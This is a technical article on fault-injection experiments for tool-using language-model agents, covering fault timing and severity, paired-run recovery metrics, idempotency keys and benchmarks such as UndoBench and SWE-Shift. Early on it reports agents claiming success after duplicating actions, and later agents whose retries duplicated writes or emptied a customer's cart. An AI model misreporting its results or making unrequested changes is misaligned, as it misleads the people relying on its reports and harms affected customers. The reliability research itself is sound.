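# Choosing when to inject a fault and how severe to make it in agent recovery experiments

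## What a recovery experiment varies

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are software functions that search a database, move money, send mail or edit a file. Tools fail when servers time out or permissions lapse, and sometimes they return a well-formed response that contains a wrong number. A recovery experiment tests how an agent copes with such problems by deliberately causing one, called a fault, partway through a task. It then compares the outcome with that of a clean run, in which no fault is introduced. Most experiments of this kind date from 2026, and their recovery rates differ widely, partly because of choices the experimenters made before running any agent.

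Engineers in dependable computing were injecting faults into hardware, operating systems and programming interfaces long before agents existed, and Netflix later began routinely disrupting its own live services, an approach known as chaos engineering. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, takes two rules from research on cloud storage and databases, namely that experimenters should write down the expected recovery before injecting a fault (2011) and should choose where to inject it by working backwards from the events that a good outcome depends on (2015). Experiments on agents can also measure how the agent interprets the situation. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, points out that an agent's output shows this, whereas conventional software has no awareness of a fault.

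### The agent loop and the injector

Suppose a customer wants $50 back, and a customer-service agent has to look up the order, issue a refund and email the customer. The model receives the task and a description of each tool, then writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and writes the next call. This loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool or the run reaches a cap (15 tool calls in Kraishan's experiments). The refund job needs three calls and a closing message.

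Aayush Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, divides such a task into four parts: a description, a starting state, a set of tools, and a verifier that compares the starting and final states and returns success or failure. Here the verifier would check for a $50 refund on the order and an email to the customer. It ignores the agent's closing message, which can wrongly report success. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found that agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

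A correct final state can still hide errors made along the way. Suppose the agent pays the refund twice, notices, and charges the customer $50 to correct the balance. The balance is right, but the customer has had two refunds and a charge. Li therefore grades each run against a ledger of every action that took effect, and counts a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it. The measure of success can determine the result. In the invoice-recording task from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), an agent that simply retried already had a high rate of task success. Adding a check before each retry still reduced duplicate writes, an improvement that task success alone would mostly have missed.

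An injector, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, produces the fault. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built one for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. For each call, the injector reads the tool's name and arguments, draws a fault or no fault from a seeded schedule, applies the result and writes a log entry. It requires no changes to the agent or the tool.

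An injector can apply a fault by replying to the agent without contacting the tool, or by passing the call to the tool and altering the response. In the refund job, this choice makes a $50 difference, because only a call that reaches the tool moves money. For a recoverable fault such as a timeout, Gupta's algorithm in *ReliabilityBench* returns an error message without running the tool. An agent that blindly repeats every timed-out call can therefore never pay twice in that benchmark, so it scores as well as a careful agent.

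### Four choices that affect one another

The experimenter has to decide where the fault occurs, how severe it is, whether it is the only fault, and whether the task can still be completed afterwards. These four choices are not independent.

A recovery experiment varies the injection point, the place in the run where the fault occurs. If an order lookup times out, the agent can safely repeat it because reading a record changes nothing. If a refund call times out, repeating it is also safe if the request never reached the payment service. But if the service paid and only the confirmation was lost, a retry could issue a second refund. The agent cannot tell from the timeout message which of these happened. Li's test environment returns an identical timeout whether the action never ran, ran but its response was lost, or is still in progress and will take effect 90 simulated seconds after the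 request.

A careful agent would check the payment records before trying again. That settles the matter when only the confirmation was lost, but a refund still in flight is not in the records yet, so the careful agent checks, finds nothing and pays again. In Li's September 2026 tests, frontier models that had instructions to act exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when the confirmation was lost and in 56% when the request was in flight. (Li's own refund tool ignores repeats, so the duplicates there come from other actions. The example here assumes a refund tool that pays every time.)

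A retry can also succeed by luck. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) consider an agent whose call times out and who then runs a lookup that may be out of date and gets "not found". They replay the agent's decision in every hidden state that fits this evidence: the original call failed for good, is still running, or succeeded but doesn't appear in the lookup yet. An unprotected retry completes the task in the first state and duplicates the action in the other two. An experiment that injects timeouts only before the action takes effect would record that retry as a recovery every time. Liu and colleagues score whether the evidence justified the retry separately from whether it worked, which seems right.

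Severity, the strength of a fault, means little until the experimenter states how it is measured, such as by how often calls fail, how much information is missing, or how long the fault lasts. If the measure is duration, a transient fault clears when the agent repeats the call, while a permanent one lasts for the whole run. An agent can recover from a single failure of a refund tool by calling it again, but if the tool fails permanently and no other tool can issue the refund, no agent can finish the task. Increasing the severity has then made the fault unrecoverable, so the fall in success no longer reflects the agent's skill alone.

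Severity also depends on the fault's position, so the same setting can cause different amounts of damage. One of Kraishan's faults is silent, meaning that the tool returns a plausible but wrong result without an error message. It can shift a number by 20 to 60 percent. In the order lookup, it could turn $50 into $70, and the agent would refund $70. In the email tool's response, it might change a message number that nothing uses again.

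Some experiments change a fault's severity and the operations it affects at the same time. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested agents on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, with rate limits that made the agent wait one second or five. The one-second limit applied to creating an issue (a ticket), while the five-second limit applied to a wider set of write operations. Gupta warns that comparing them does not isolate the effect of the longer wait.

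Two or more faults in the same run can prevent a recovery that would be possible after any one of them alone. For example, a refund might time out after the money has moved, and the tool for reading payment records might fail as well. If the tool worked, the agent could confirm the payment and go on to the email, and it would not need the records at all if the refund had returned a normal response. With both faults, it has no safe way to find out whether the money moved, so its best move may be to stop and ask a person, even though neither fault is more severe than it would be alone. Some designs leave the number of faults to chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies a fault rate to each tool step, so longer tasks are more likely to have at least one fault.

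The last thing to vary is whether the fault is recoverable, meaning that some sequence of permitted actions still completes the original task. Some benchmarks prove this for each task. Kraishan's faults are recoverable by design because they fire once and later calls behave normally. *AgentFaultBench* deliberately includes an unrecoverable condition, which withdraws the agent's permission after a write has gone through and blocks full completion. In one of Gupta's experiments, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 completed none of the 288 runs in that condition, under any of four recovery policies. Gupta keeps blocked runs in the overall score, which is defensible but lowers the success rate by an amount that no improvement in the agent could make up.

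Another question is what counts as a good run when success is impossible. Jarmak killed a simple pipeline just after it requested a code merge but before it recorded the result. On restart, it requested the merge again and reported success. A guarded version requested the merge only once, alerted a person and marked the job as failed. Jarmak considers the failed job more reliable, although a success rate alone would rank it lower.

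### Three measures from paired runs

To separate the effect of a fault from failures that would have happened without it, experimenters pair a clean run with a faulted run on the same task, with the same settings and seed (the number that fixes the random choices the experimenter controls). For each task $i$ out of $N$, let $C_i$ be 1 if the clean run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $F_i$ be the same for the faulted run. The three measures below are computed from these values.

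$$\text{success under fault} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i$$

$$\text{drop from the clean run} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i$$

$$\text{conditional recovery rate} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) defines the conditional recovery rate using only tasks that the agent completed when no fault was injected, and notes that the rate is undefined if there are no such tasks.

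Suppose agent A attempts 100 tasks. It completes 80 in clean runs. Under fault, it completes 40 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Its success rate under fault is therefore 40%, a drop of 40 percentage points from the clean rate of 80%, and its conditional recovery is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the clean run | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Tasks completed in both runs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
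| Tasks completed only under fault | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Success under fault | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Drop from the clean run | 40 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| Conditional recovery rate | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Agents A and B perform equally well under fault, but B performs worse than A without faults and is hardly affected by them. Agent C completes ten tasks under fault that it failed without one. A fault is unlikely to help an agent issue a refund, so the likely cause is chance, since the same agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task.

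Chance is a serious problem for paired measures. If an agent completes any task 80% of the time, at random, then a fault that does nothing will still produce a conditional recovery rate near 80%, and a reader could blame the fault for the missing 20%. Kraishan measured how large this effect can be in a study published in October 2026, using six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan counts a faulted run as recovered if it ends in the same state as the clean run, so the baseline for recovery is 63.3%, not 100%. Only removing a tool clearly lowered recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. The effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and silently altered values were within the normal variation between runs.

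A second clean run of each task is a better safeguard against this than a shared seed, because it shows how often two runs agree when neither has a fault. A shared seed for the environment and the fault schedule may not control how a hosted model samples its words.

The injector itself might also disturb the agent. To test for this, Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without the injector, with an injector that passed everything through unchanged, and with faults switched on. The first two conditions did not differ significantly, although the researchers could not rule out a slight effect in one setup. They then used the pass-through runs as the baseline for measuring the effect of faults. In results from October 2026, the average task-completion score for gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a loss of 60%.

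### Whether the agent met the fault

All of these measures assume that the agent encountered the fault scheduled for its run. Suppose the schedule calls for a timeout on the email tool, but the agent issues the refund and stops without calling that tool. The run fails without the fault ever firing, but it is counted as a failure to recover. The opposite error occurs when the agent finishes the job without calling the faulty tool and is credited with a recovery that never happened. Experimenters therefore need to record exposure, meaning whether the agent encountered the scheduled fault.

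A large share of scheduled faults can fail to reach the agent. Kraishan's timeouts fired in 99% of their trials, but the missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults could fire only when the agent called one particular tool, and they did so in 71% and 74% of trials, respectively. Kraishan excluded the trials in which a fault never fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. Iannillo and colleagues scheduled faults for 450 runs, but no fault occurred in 55 of them. The agent called no tool in 29 of those runs, and in the other 26 the injector drew an intermittent fault that never switched on. Excluding the 55 runs raises the measured loss from 60% to 67%.

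The larger figure is not necessarily better. Agents that avoid a fault differ from those that meet it, often because of how they were already handling the task. The 55 runs without a fault had averaged 7.61 in their clean versions, against 8.15 for the rest, so Iannillo and colleagues do not treat them as a randomised control group.

*AgentFaultBench* gives a clearer example, using a message instead of a fault. Its agents received advice or a neutral reminder only if they tried to finish with required steps missing. In 23 pairs of runs, only one of the two agents received a message and the outcomes differed. The agent without a message did better in all 23. An agent that has completed every required step never triggers a message, so this result doesn't show that messages do harm. Gupta therefore draws no causal conclusions from groups selected this way. It is sensible to report the result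 for all scheduled runs, which preserves the original assignment, alongside the result for exposed runs.

An experiment must also define what counts as exposure to a fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires that the fault take effect and that the faulty response reach the agent. Jarmak discards a trial as invalid unless the process's exit status confirms the intended kill. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) does not infer a fault from a missing receipt. The original trials could not distinguish a lost response from a late one, so Xu ran a further set with added receipts.

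Without such records, even the stated fault rate can be misleading. The pseudocode in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) starts a fault on 20% of calls by default, but the injector then tries up to three times to get the call through, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so an agent would see a fault on only about 2% of its calls.

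## Faults before, during and after an external change

When a refund call times out, the agent's next step should depend on whether the customer already has the money. *UndoBench* (Sah and colleagues, October 2026) therefore places one fault in each run and defines its position relative to the moment when a tool call changes something outside the agent, such as a bank balance, a database table or a running service. A step number would not distinguish these cases, since a timeout at step three can leave the refund unpaid, half-processed or paid.

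### Five positions for one fault

The benchmark names five positions, which the table applies to the refund.

| Position of the fault | What it means for the refund | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The request never reaches the payment service | On 12 workflows |
| During the change | The service has started to process the refund and stops partway | On 4 workflows |
| After the change, before confirmation | The customer has the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives | On 12 workflows |
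| After confirmation, before the agent saves its progress | The agent's program crashes and restarts with no record of the confirmation | No |
| During an undo | The agent tries to reverse a mistaken refund, and the reversal fails | No |

A fault after the change but before confirmation is a lost acknowledgment, and a retry could then pay the customer twice. Sah and colleagues did not test a crash after confirmation because their test software could not reproduce one faithfully.

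### How the benchmark scores a run

In the experiments on faults before a change, Sah and colleagues compared the prompts in each pair of clean and faulted runs up to the fault. The prompts matched in all 3,028 pairs whose clean run succeeded, so the two runs in each of those pairs had not diverged before the fault. The runs could still differ by chance afterwards.

Two checks then grade the run. One inspects what exists at the end: the databases, Git history, stored files and customer records. The other reads a log written by the software between the agent and its tools. Each entry records the tool, its target and its arguments, whether the change took effect, and whether the confirmation reached the agent. If $c_k$ is the number of changes that took effect on target $k$, the number of duplicates in the run is

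$$\text{dup} = \sum_k \max(0,\; c_k - 1).$$

A run counts as recovered only if the final state is right, every required change took effect and there are no duplicates.

Sah and colleagues tested the checks on 72 constructed cases, six for each held-out workflow, including a duplicated change, an omitted change and a corrupted final state. The checks classified all 72 correctly. Earlier, a logging fault had left one field in the results empty, so the rate of exactly-once completion first came out at 0% for every method. The researchers recomputed the rate from the original logs without rerunning any agent.

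### The effect of timing

*UndoBench* has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases, cloud services and messaging. Sah and colleagues used 14 for development and 10 for validation, and held out 12 for the final tests. The main study covered only lost acknowledgments. They ran two small open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, in two agent frameworks with three recovery methods and 20 seeds, for a total of 2,880 pairs. The agents completed 83.54% of clean runs, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.72%.

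The timing comparison used two hosted models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. With plain retries, conditional recovery across the 12 held-out workflows was 78.44% when the fault came before the change and 21.48% when it came after the change but before confirmation. Different sets of clean runs succeeded in the two experiments, but this hardly affected the comparison, since the rates were 79.00% and 21.67% on the 743 pairs that qualified in both.

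Retrying before the change is safe because there is nothing to duplicate. The log contains no duplicates among the qualifying pairs, though about a fifth of those pairs still failed. Retrying after the change repeats work that is already done.

Only four of the 12 workflows have an intermediate state in which a fault could leave a change half-finished. The conditional recovery rates below are for those four.

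| Recovery method | Before | During | After, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Verify before retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client attaches to a request so the server can recognise and ignore repeats. In verify-before-retry, the client checks the state of the outside system before deciding whether to resend the call.

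The direction of the before-and-after result is well supported, but its size is not. Twenty seeds of one workflow are not 20 independent tests, so Sah and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole workflows. The gap of 57 points has a 95% interval from 28 to 85. With only 12 workflows, and no successful clean runs on one of them, the average depends heavily on which workflows the benchmark includes. In the main study, for example, the Llama models with plain retries recovered from a lost acknowledgment every time on three workflows, never on five others, and some of the time on three more.

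The plain-retry score also reflects the models' own behavior less than it seems to. A wrapper around the tools repeats a failed call up to three times, with growing pauses, whenever it receives an error, so the duplicate may already exist before the model has a decision to make. In the main study, faulted runs used 56% more tool calls than clean ones but only 14% more model calls, as expected if the wrapper did most of the retrying. Among the hosted models, this setup produced duplicates in 58% of runs, compared with 0.5% of episodes after a lost confirmation in Li's tests. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but 21.48% is a score for a model and a retry wrapper together, and a different wrapper could change it a lot.

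### Was the half-finished change repairable?

A recovery rate of exactly zero could mean that the agents were bad at repairing half-finished changes, or that they had no way to do so. The appendix to *UndoBench* gives evidence for each workflow that helps to distinguish these explanations. Each recovery method had 80 pairs per workflow.

The cloud workflow starts a new version of a service beside the old one and then switches traffic to it. Plain retry deployed the new version again in all 80 runs and failed every time. Verify-before-retry detected that the new version was already there, skipped the second deployment, switched the traffic and recovered in all 80 runs. A permitted way to recover therefore existed, so plain retry's 0% recovery rate on this workflow is a failure of the method.

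The Git workflow creates a software release. The fault left behind a lock file, which stopped Git from continuing. Git uses this file to prevent two processes from writing at once. A person with access to the machine would delete it. No method recovered in any of its 80 runs. The log for plain retry shows duplicates in 26 runs and neither duplicates nor missing changes in the other 54, so those 54 must have failed on the final state. That would fit a repository that was still locked, and the results don't show that the agents had an action to remove the lock.

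The storage workflow copies an object from one location to another. Verify-before-retry could check whether an object existed but could not detect an unfinished upload, so it uploaded the object again. Under every method, all 80 runs ended with every required change in place and at least one duplicate. The copy itself may well have been complete, but if the log counts the interrupted upload as a change, finishing the copy always adds a second one, and no agent could pass.

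The database migration workflow alters the structure of a database and writes an audit log. The fault left a table partly created but missing from the database's catalogue, so a lookup returned incorrect information. The workflow may also have failed for another reason. The three percentages in the "before" column of the table above each correspond to 240 recoveries, out of 310 to 312 qualifying pairs. Those totals would result if the other three workflows always recovered and the migration never did. If so, the migration failed even when the fault had changed nothing, and its 0% recovery rate during the change is not evidence about half-finished states.

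So the headline figure combines one workflow that had a demonstrated repair with three that did not. Sah and colleagues similarly conclude that being able to inspect the damage is not enough if no permitted action repairs it. The cloud result, 0 out of 80 with plain retry and 80 out of 80 with a check first, is the usable one for comparing agents. The other three results may reflect the tasks more than the agents.

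### Checking first, and never retrying

Verify-before-retry does best after a lost acknowledgment, scoring 75.00% compared with 43.13% for plain retry. It makes almost no difference when the fault occurs before the external change. Sah and colleagues added this method after the main study, so it was not part of the planned comparison.

In another set of 960 lost-acknowledgment pairs, verify-before-retry recovered in every qualifying pair. On seven of the 12 workflows, however, the method had no way to check whether the change had happened, so it declined to retry, and the run passed. Because every fault in this experiment came after the change, declining was always right, and an agent that never retried anything would have done just as well. In real timeouts, some requests never arrive, and the same policy would leave those jobs undone. The timeout in *ReliabilityBench* has the opposite bias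 and rewards agents that always retry.

A fair test would return the same error message for both kinds of fault and score one policy on both. *UndoBench* comes close, since it also ran verify-before-retry with faults before the change, and the method recovered 587 pairs. At most 320 of those can have come from the four workflows that the method could inspect and the agents could complete. The method must therefore have retried on some of the workflows where it did not retry after a lost acknowledgment. It must have had some way to distinguish the two situations, possibly because the two faults produced different error messages. If so, its task was easier than that of an agent facing Li's identical timeouts.

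### Removing duplicates at the server

Idempotency keys avoid the need to guess if the server checks them. The client in *UndoBench* computes each key from the task, the tool's name and the arguments, so a repeated call carries the same key. Only three of the 12 held-out workflows used a server that checked the key. Three more were protected in other ways, such as by a database rule against duplicates, and the key had no effect on the remaining six. In the main study, adding keys raised conditional recovery from 42.77% to 53.49%, with an interval of zero to 24 points for the gain.

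Sah and colleagues then gave all 12 workflows a server that removed duplicates. With the hosted models, conditional recovery after a lost acknowledgment rose to 97.24%, compared with 33.20% for keys under the original servers, and the duplicates disappeared. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 came from invalid model responses before any tool call and four from malformed output later in the run. The largest improvement in the benchmark thus came from changing the tools without changing the models. Comparing recovery rates between benchmarks therefore requires knowing how their servers handle repeated requests.

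Even when a duplicate is prevented, the agent may not know whether the job is done. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu separates the two problems by replaying captured model responses instead of using a live model. Xu captured 96 responses from 24 constructed cases and ran them through several versions of the runtime, the software that executes an agent's tool calls. The faults included crashes before the change and crashes after the change but before the runtime had recorded it as complete. The second kind is close to the crash after confirmation, which *UndoBench* did not test.

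Among 200 comparisons involving such crashes or replayed requests, the simpler runtimes repeated a change in 117 and the full runtime in none. Xu then switched off the full runtime's reconciliation step, which checks with the outside system after a failure to see whether the change took effect. The runtime still made no duplicate changes, but it could no longer establish what had happened in any of the 100 cases where the crash followed the change. With reconciliation, it resolved all 100. A separate set of trials with lost or delayed responses showed the same pattern. A benchmark that counted only duplicates would rate the runtime the same with or without reconciliation.

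Whether a runtime repeated a change also depended on the type of operation. When a response was lost or delayed, each simple runtime repeated every alert it added and every ticket update it made. It never repeated a change to the status of a case, because that operation first checks the current status and rejects a second attempt. Repeating a ticket update leaves the ticket with the same contents, so Xu's count includes repeats that may do no harm.

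These protections slow the runtime down. On Linux, the full runtime handled about 42 operations per second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. It also does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems reuse the same 24 cases, so Xu warns against treating them as thousands of independent tests.

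### The same two positions on a GitLab server

*AgentFaultBench* (November 2026) also injects faults before and after a change, but its results suggest the opposite. Gupta ran agents against a real GitLab installation, where they had to read some files, create one issue, write one report and verify the result. In one condition, the software between the agent and GitLab never forwards a write request. In another, GitLab carries out the write, but the software hides the response.

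An early study compared agents with and without guards that control retries, prevent duplicate writes and require proof of completion. The table shows how many runs out of 24 met all of the task's requirements.

| Model | No guards: request not sent | No guards: response lost | Guards: request not sent | Guards: response lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 | 18 | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24 | 23 | 15 | 18 |
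| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 19 | 11 | 20 |

Without guards, GPT-4o mini has more trouble with faults after the change than before it, as *UndoBench* would predict. With guards, it has more trouble with faults before the change. The guards help slightly when the response is lost, but they cut the model's successes by more than half when the request was never sent. A plausible reason is that rules against duplicates also discourage the model from retrying an unsent request. The guards also included a 60-second limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any single rule. GPT-4o mini completed all 24 clean runs with or without guards, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

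GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern under a later automatic recovery policy, reaching the correct final state in 1 of 12 runs when the request was not sent and in 8 of 12 when the response was lost. Under the same policy, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in all 11 runs with a known outcome when the request was not sent and in all 12 when the response was lost. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all 12 runs in both cases. The timing effect that *UndoBench* measured can therefore reverse depending on the guards and disappear with a stronger model, at least on tasks this small.

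A second run of the later policy adds advice, and here the lost response in *AgentFaultBench* is less severe than a real one because the intermediate software receives GitLab's reply before hiding it. The advice could therefore include the number of the issue the agent had just created. Gupta points out that this information would not exist if the reply had been lost on the network. In a follow-up on GPT-4o mini, which also covered runs with an out-of-date read after the lost response, removing the number made no visible difference. Agents succeeded in 47 of 48 runs without it and 46 of 48 with it. Even without the number, the advice drew on other records that a deployed system might not keep.

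No agent can produce both the issue and the report in the condition that revokes its permission after its first write. Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero there, as the older models did, and Gupta calculates that an agent facing six equally weighted conditions including this one cannot score above five sixths. This condition has a label that explains the zero, but the half-finished Git, storage and database workflows in *UndoBench* do not, so readers have to work out from the appendix what those zeros mean.

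### Harm after failures that nobody injected

Half-finished work also arises without an injected fault. Some agents write a block of code that makes several tool calls, and if the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied such failures in recorded runs from AppWorld, a test environment where agents write Python code to operate shopping, payment, mail and other applications. Among 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 failed blocks that had made at least one write call before the error. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote the code and issued the writes again.

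They replayed a sample of 200 episodes from ten models and compared the database before the failure, just after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed a partial execution in 145 episodes. Of the 143 whose outcome they could determine, 30 had a harmful recovery, meaning one that made a change the task did not allow. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a harmful recovery rate of 24.6% (interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

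This rate is not comparable with the 0% in *UndoBench*. The AppWorld failures fall between complete tool calls, whereas the *UndoBench* faults can interrupt a single operation, and an AppWorld recovery can be harmless without finishing the task. The partial execution also may not have caused all of the harm, since an agent that orders the wrong product after an error might have ordered it without the error. Nearly all of the confirmed cases come from the shopping application. The study adds a list of things that go wrong when no experimenter has chosen the fault.

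Duplicates made up 20 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In four, the agent destroyed something that existed before the failure, such as the contents of a customer's shopping cart. In the other six, it made a new, incorrect change, such as saving the text of a message as a street address. Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple detector that looks for repeated calls. It found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries in the wider sample. A recovery experiment that measures safety by duplicates alone would miss many harmful recoveries, which is a good reason to check the final state as well as the log. The final-state check has to include data unrelated to the task, or it will miss damage such as an emptied cart.

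Idempotency keys are harder to use here because the agent rewrites its code, so a repeated call may not look the same. In a pilot of 17 episodes, Trofimov and Novikov let a model, gpt-oss-20b, supply its own identifier for each operation. Harm followed in six episodes without identifiers and in five with them. The model tended to give the same operation a new identifier when repeating it, so the repeat could not be recognized as a duplicate.

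They also calculated what would have happened if the system had derived the identifier from the content of the call, much as *UndoBench* does. This would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how loosely they compared the arguments. In 30 episodes, it would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, after clearing the cart and having an order rejected, an agent has to add the same product again, and a server that ignored the repeated call would leave the cart empty. The keys in *UndoBench* rely on identical calls within a task being the same operation, so its 97.24% applies to tools for which that is true.

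## Early and late positions in a run

A lost confirmation can occur at the third step of a run or the thirtieth. *UndoBench* places faults relative to an external change, so it does not distinguish these cases. By the thirtieth step, the agent has finished more work, has a longer conversation to read and often has fewer steps left. Studies differ on whether these differences make a late fault worse than an early one, partly because they define "late" differently.

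### Four ways to fix a position

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) intercept a model's first tool call and return one of six errors instead of the result, such as a timeout, a rate limit or malformed data. They chose the first call so that every model meets the error at the same step, which separates the effect of error type from that of position. The errors lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average across 21 models, nearly all of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

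Every run that calls a tool encounters this fault. But the tasks are single-turn and the researchers score the model's next attempt, so the fault on the first call comes when the agent has no earlier work to lose and almost none left to do. The 30-point loss therefore doesn't show how the same models would handle a timeout at step 20.

The other three methods come from experiments that insert new information or changed requirements into a run. These events are not faults, though some changes to tools and running software resemble faults. The methods would also work for faults, but the results may not apply to them.

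Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, use a share of the typical run length. They remove a piece of information from a task, such as the goal or the source of the data, and give it to the agent in a message partway through. For each model and task, they take the average length $B$ of runs with complete instructions and insert the message at action

$$a = \max(1, \lfloor B\,t \rfloor), \qquad t \in \{0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.7,\ 0.9\}.$$

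If runs usually take 20 actions, the message arrives at action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. If they usually take six, the 10% and 30% positions both fall on action 1. Some of the coding tasks usually take one action, so all five positions are identical, and including these tasks in the average dilutes any effect of timing. An agent with incomplete instructions may also take more or fewer actions than $B$, so a message at "90%" could arrive halfway through its actual run.

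A reference solution gives a schedule that does not depend on the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, test coding agents on tasks where something changes during the work, such as a colleague's edit or a revised goal. They take a known solution and keep only the part before the first action whose correctness depends on the change. If that part has $N$ actions, the nine positions, labelled T10 to T90, are

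$$k_j = \left\lceil \frac{jN}{10} \right\rceil, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 9.$$

The agent under test then takes $k_j$ actions of its own before the change arrives. Suppose the reference solution has 30 actions and the thirteenth is the first to depend on the change. Then $N$ is 12, T10 comes after two actions and T90 after 11. "Late" in this benchmark means late among the actions before the first one that depends on the change, so even T90 is only a little over a third of the way through this solution. In one case the researchers describe in detail, the change arrives after the agent has read the relevant code but before it has edited anything.

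The number of actions also doesn't measure progress. After 11 actions, one agent may still be reading files while another has finished. When a reference solution has fewer than nine usable actions, the researchers split a long file read into smaller ones to reach nine, so neighbouring positions can differ by only a few lines of the file.

Tying the injection to a task milestone avoids this, because it then happens only once the agent has reached a certain stage. In *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a user might ask a web agent for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles, then ask for nonstop flights only once the search results have appeared. A language model judges when the agent has reached the milestone. *DYNAREV* measures where the milestones fell by dividing the step at which the first new request arrived by the length of a separate run with only the original request,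 capped at 100%. The mean was 56.8%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points.

Agents also differed on the same task. The median gap between the agent that reached the milestone earliest in its run and the one that reached it latest was 36.4 points, and the gap exceeded 40 points in 46.7% of tasks. Some of this spread must be due to chance, because the two lengths come from different runs. Still, injecting every fault at 57% of the run would interrupt agents at quite different stages of the work.

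| Method | Same for every agent | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| First tool call | Number of earlier tool calls (none) | Very little |
| Share of typical run length | Share of the model's usual run | Stage of the task, number of steps taken |
| Share of a reference solution | Number of actions taken | Stage of the task, share of the run |
| Task milestone | Stage of the task | Number of steps taken, number of steps left |

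Injecting the fault at a milestone looks like the best choice for most recovery experiments. Whether an agent can repair a failed refund depends on whether it has found the order, and hardly at all on what share of its steps it has used. Injecting the fault when the agent calls a chosen tool has a similar advantage. The drawbacks of using a milestone are that the model judging whether the agent has reached it can be wrong, and that an agent that never reaches it never encounters the fault. The experimenter should also record the step number at which the fault occurs, because agents can reach the same milestone with different numbers of steps left.

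### Results by position in SWE-Shift

*SWE-Shift* has the most detailed data on position. At each of the nine points, Huang and colleagues save the agent's conversation and workspace, then continue from the saved state twice, once with the change and once without. An agent gets credit for a pair if both continuations succeed, or if it had verifiably finished the task before the change was due. The benchmark has 120 scenarios, and the researchers tested 17 coding systems. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67.35% of continuations without a change and 24.79% with one, and its paired success rate was 20.34%.

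The table compares the average of the last three positions with the average of the first three, for the seven systems with published differences.

| System | Paired success, all positions | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.34% | −20.05 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.88% | −15.43 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.30% | −12.53 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.78% | −11.93 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.60% | +1.60 points |
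| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.10% | +2.20 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.30% | +2.97 points |

The four strongest systems all did much worse with late changes. If Astra's paired success at middle positions was halfway between its early and late rates, it fell from about 30% early to about 10% late. Two MiniMax systems also did worse late, while both DeepSeek systems and both Kimi systems did slightly better. The small gains could be chance, since the researchers report single values without intervals and did not control the models' randomness, but a 20-point fall is less likely to be.

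A token shortage does not explain the fall, because every continuation gets a fresh one million tokens after the save point, however late that is. The credit for finishing early, which can be calculated from the published rates, does not explain the gains either. Astra's success rate without a change was 67.35%, and it kept 30.20% of that. This gives 20.34%, its entire paired score, so it received essentially no credit for finishing early. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the credit comes to about 0.4 points. Even if all of it fell in the last three positions, it would account for only 1.2 of the 2.97 points gained.

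The fall more likely occurs because a strong agent has already written code by the later positions and has to revise it, while a weak agent is still reading. The published figures do not test this.

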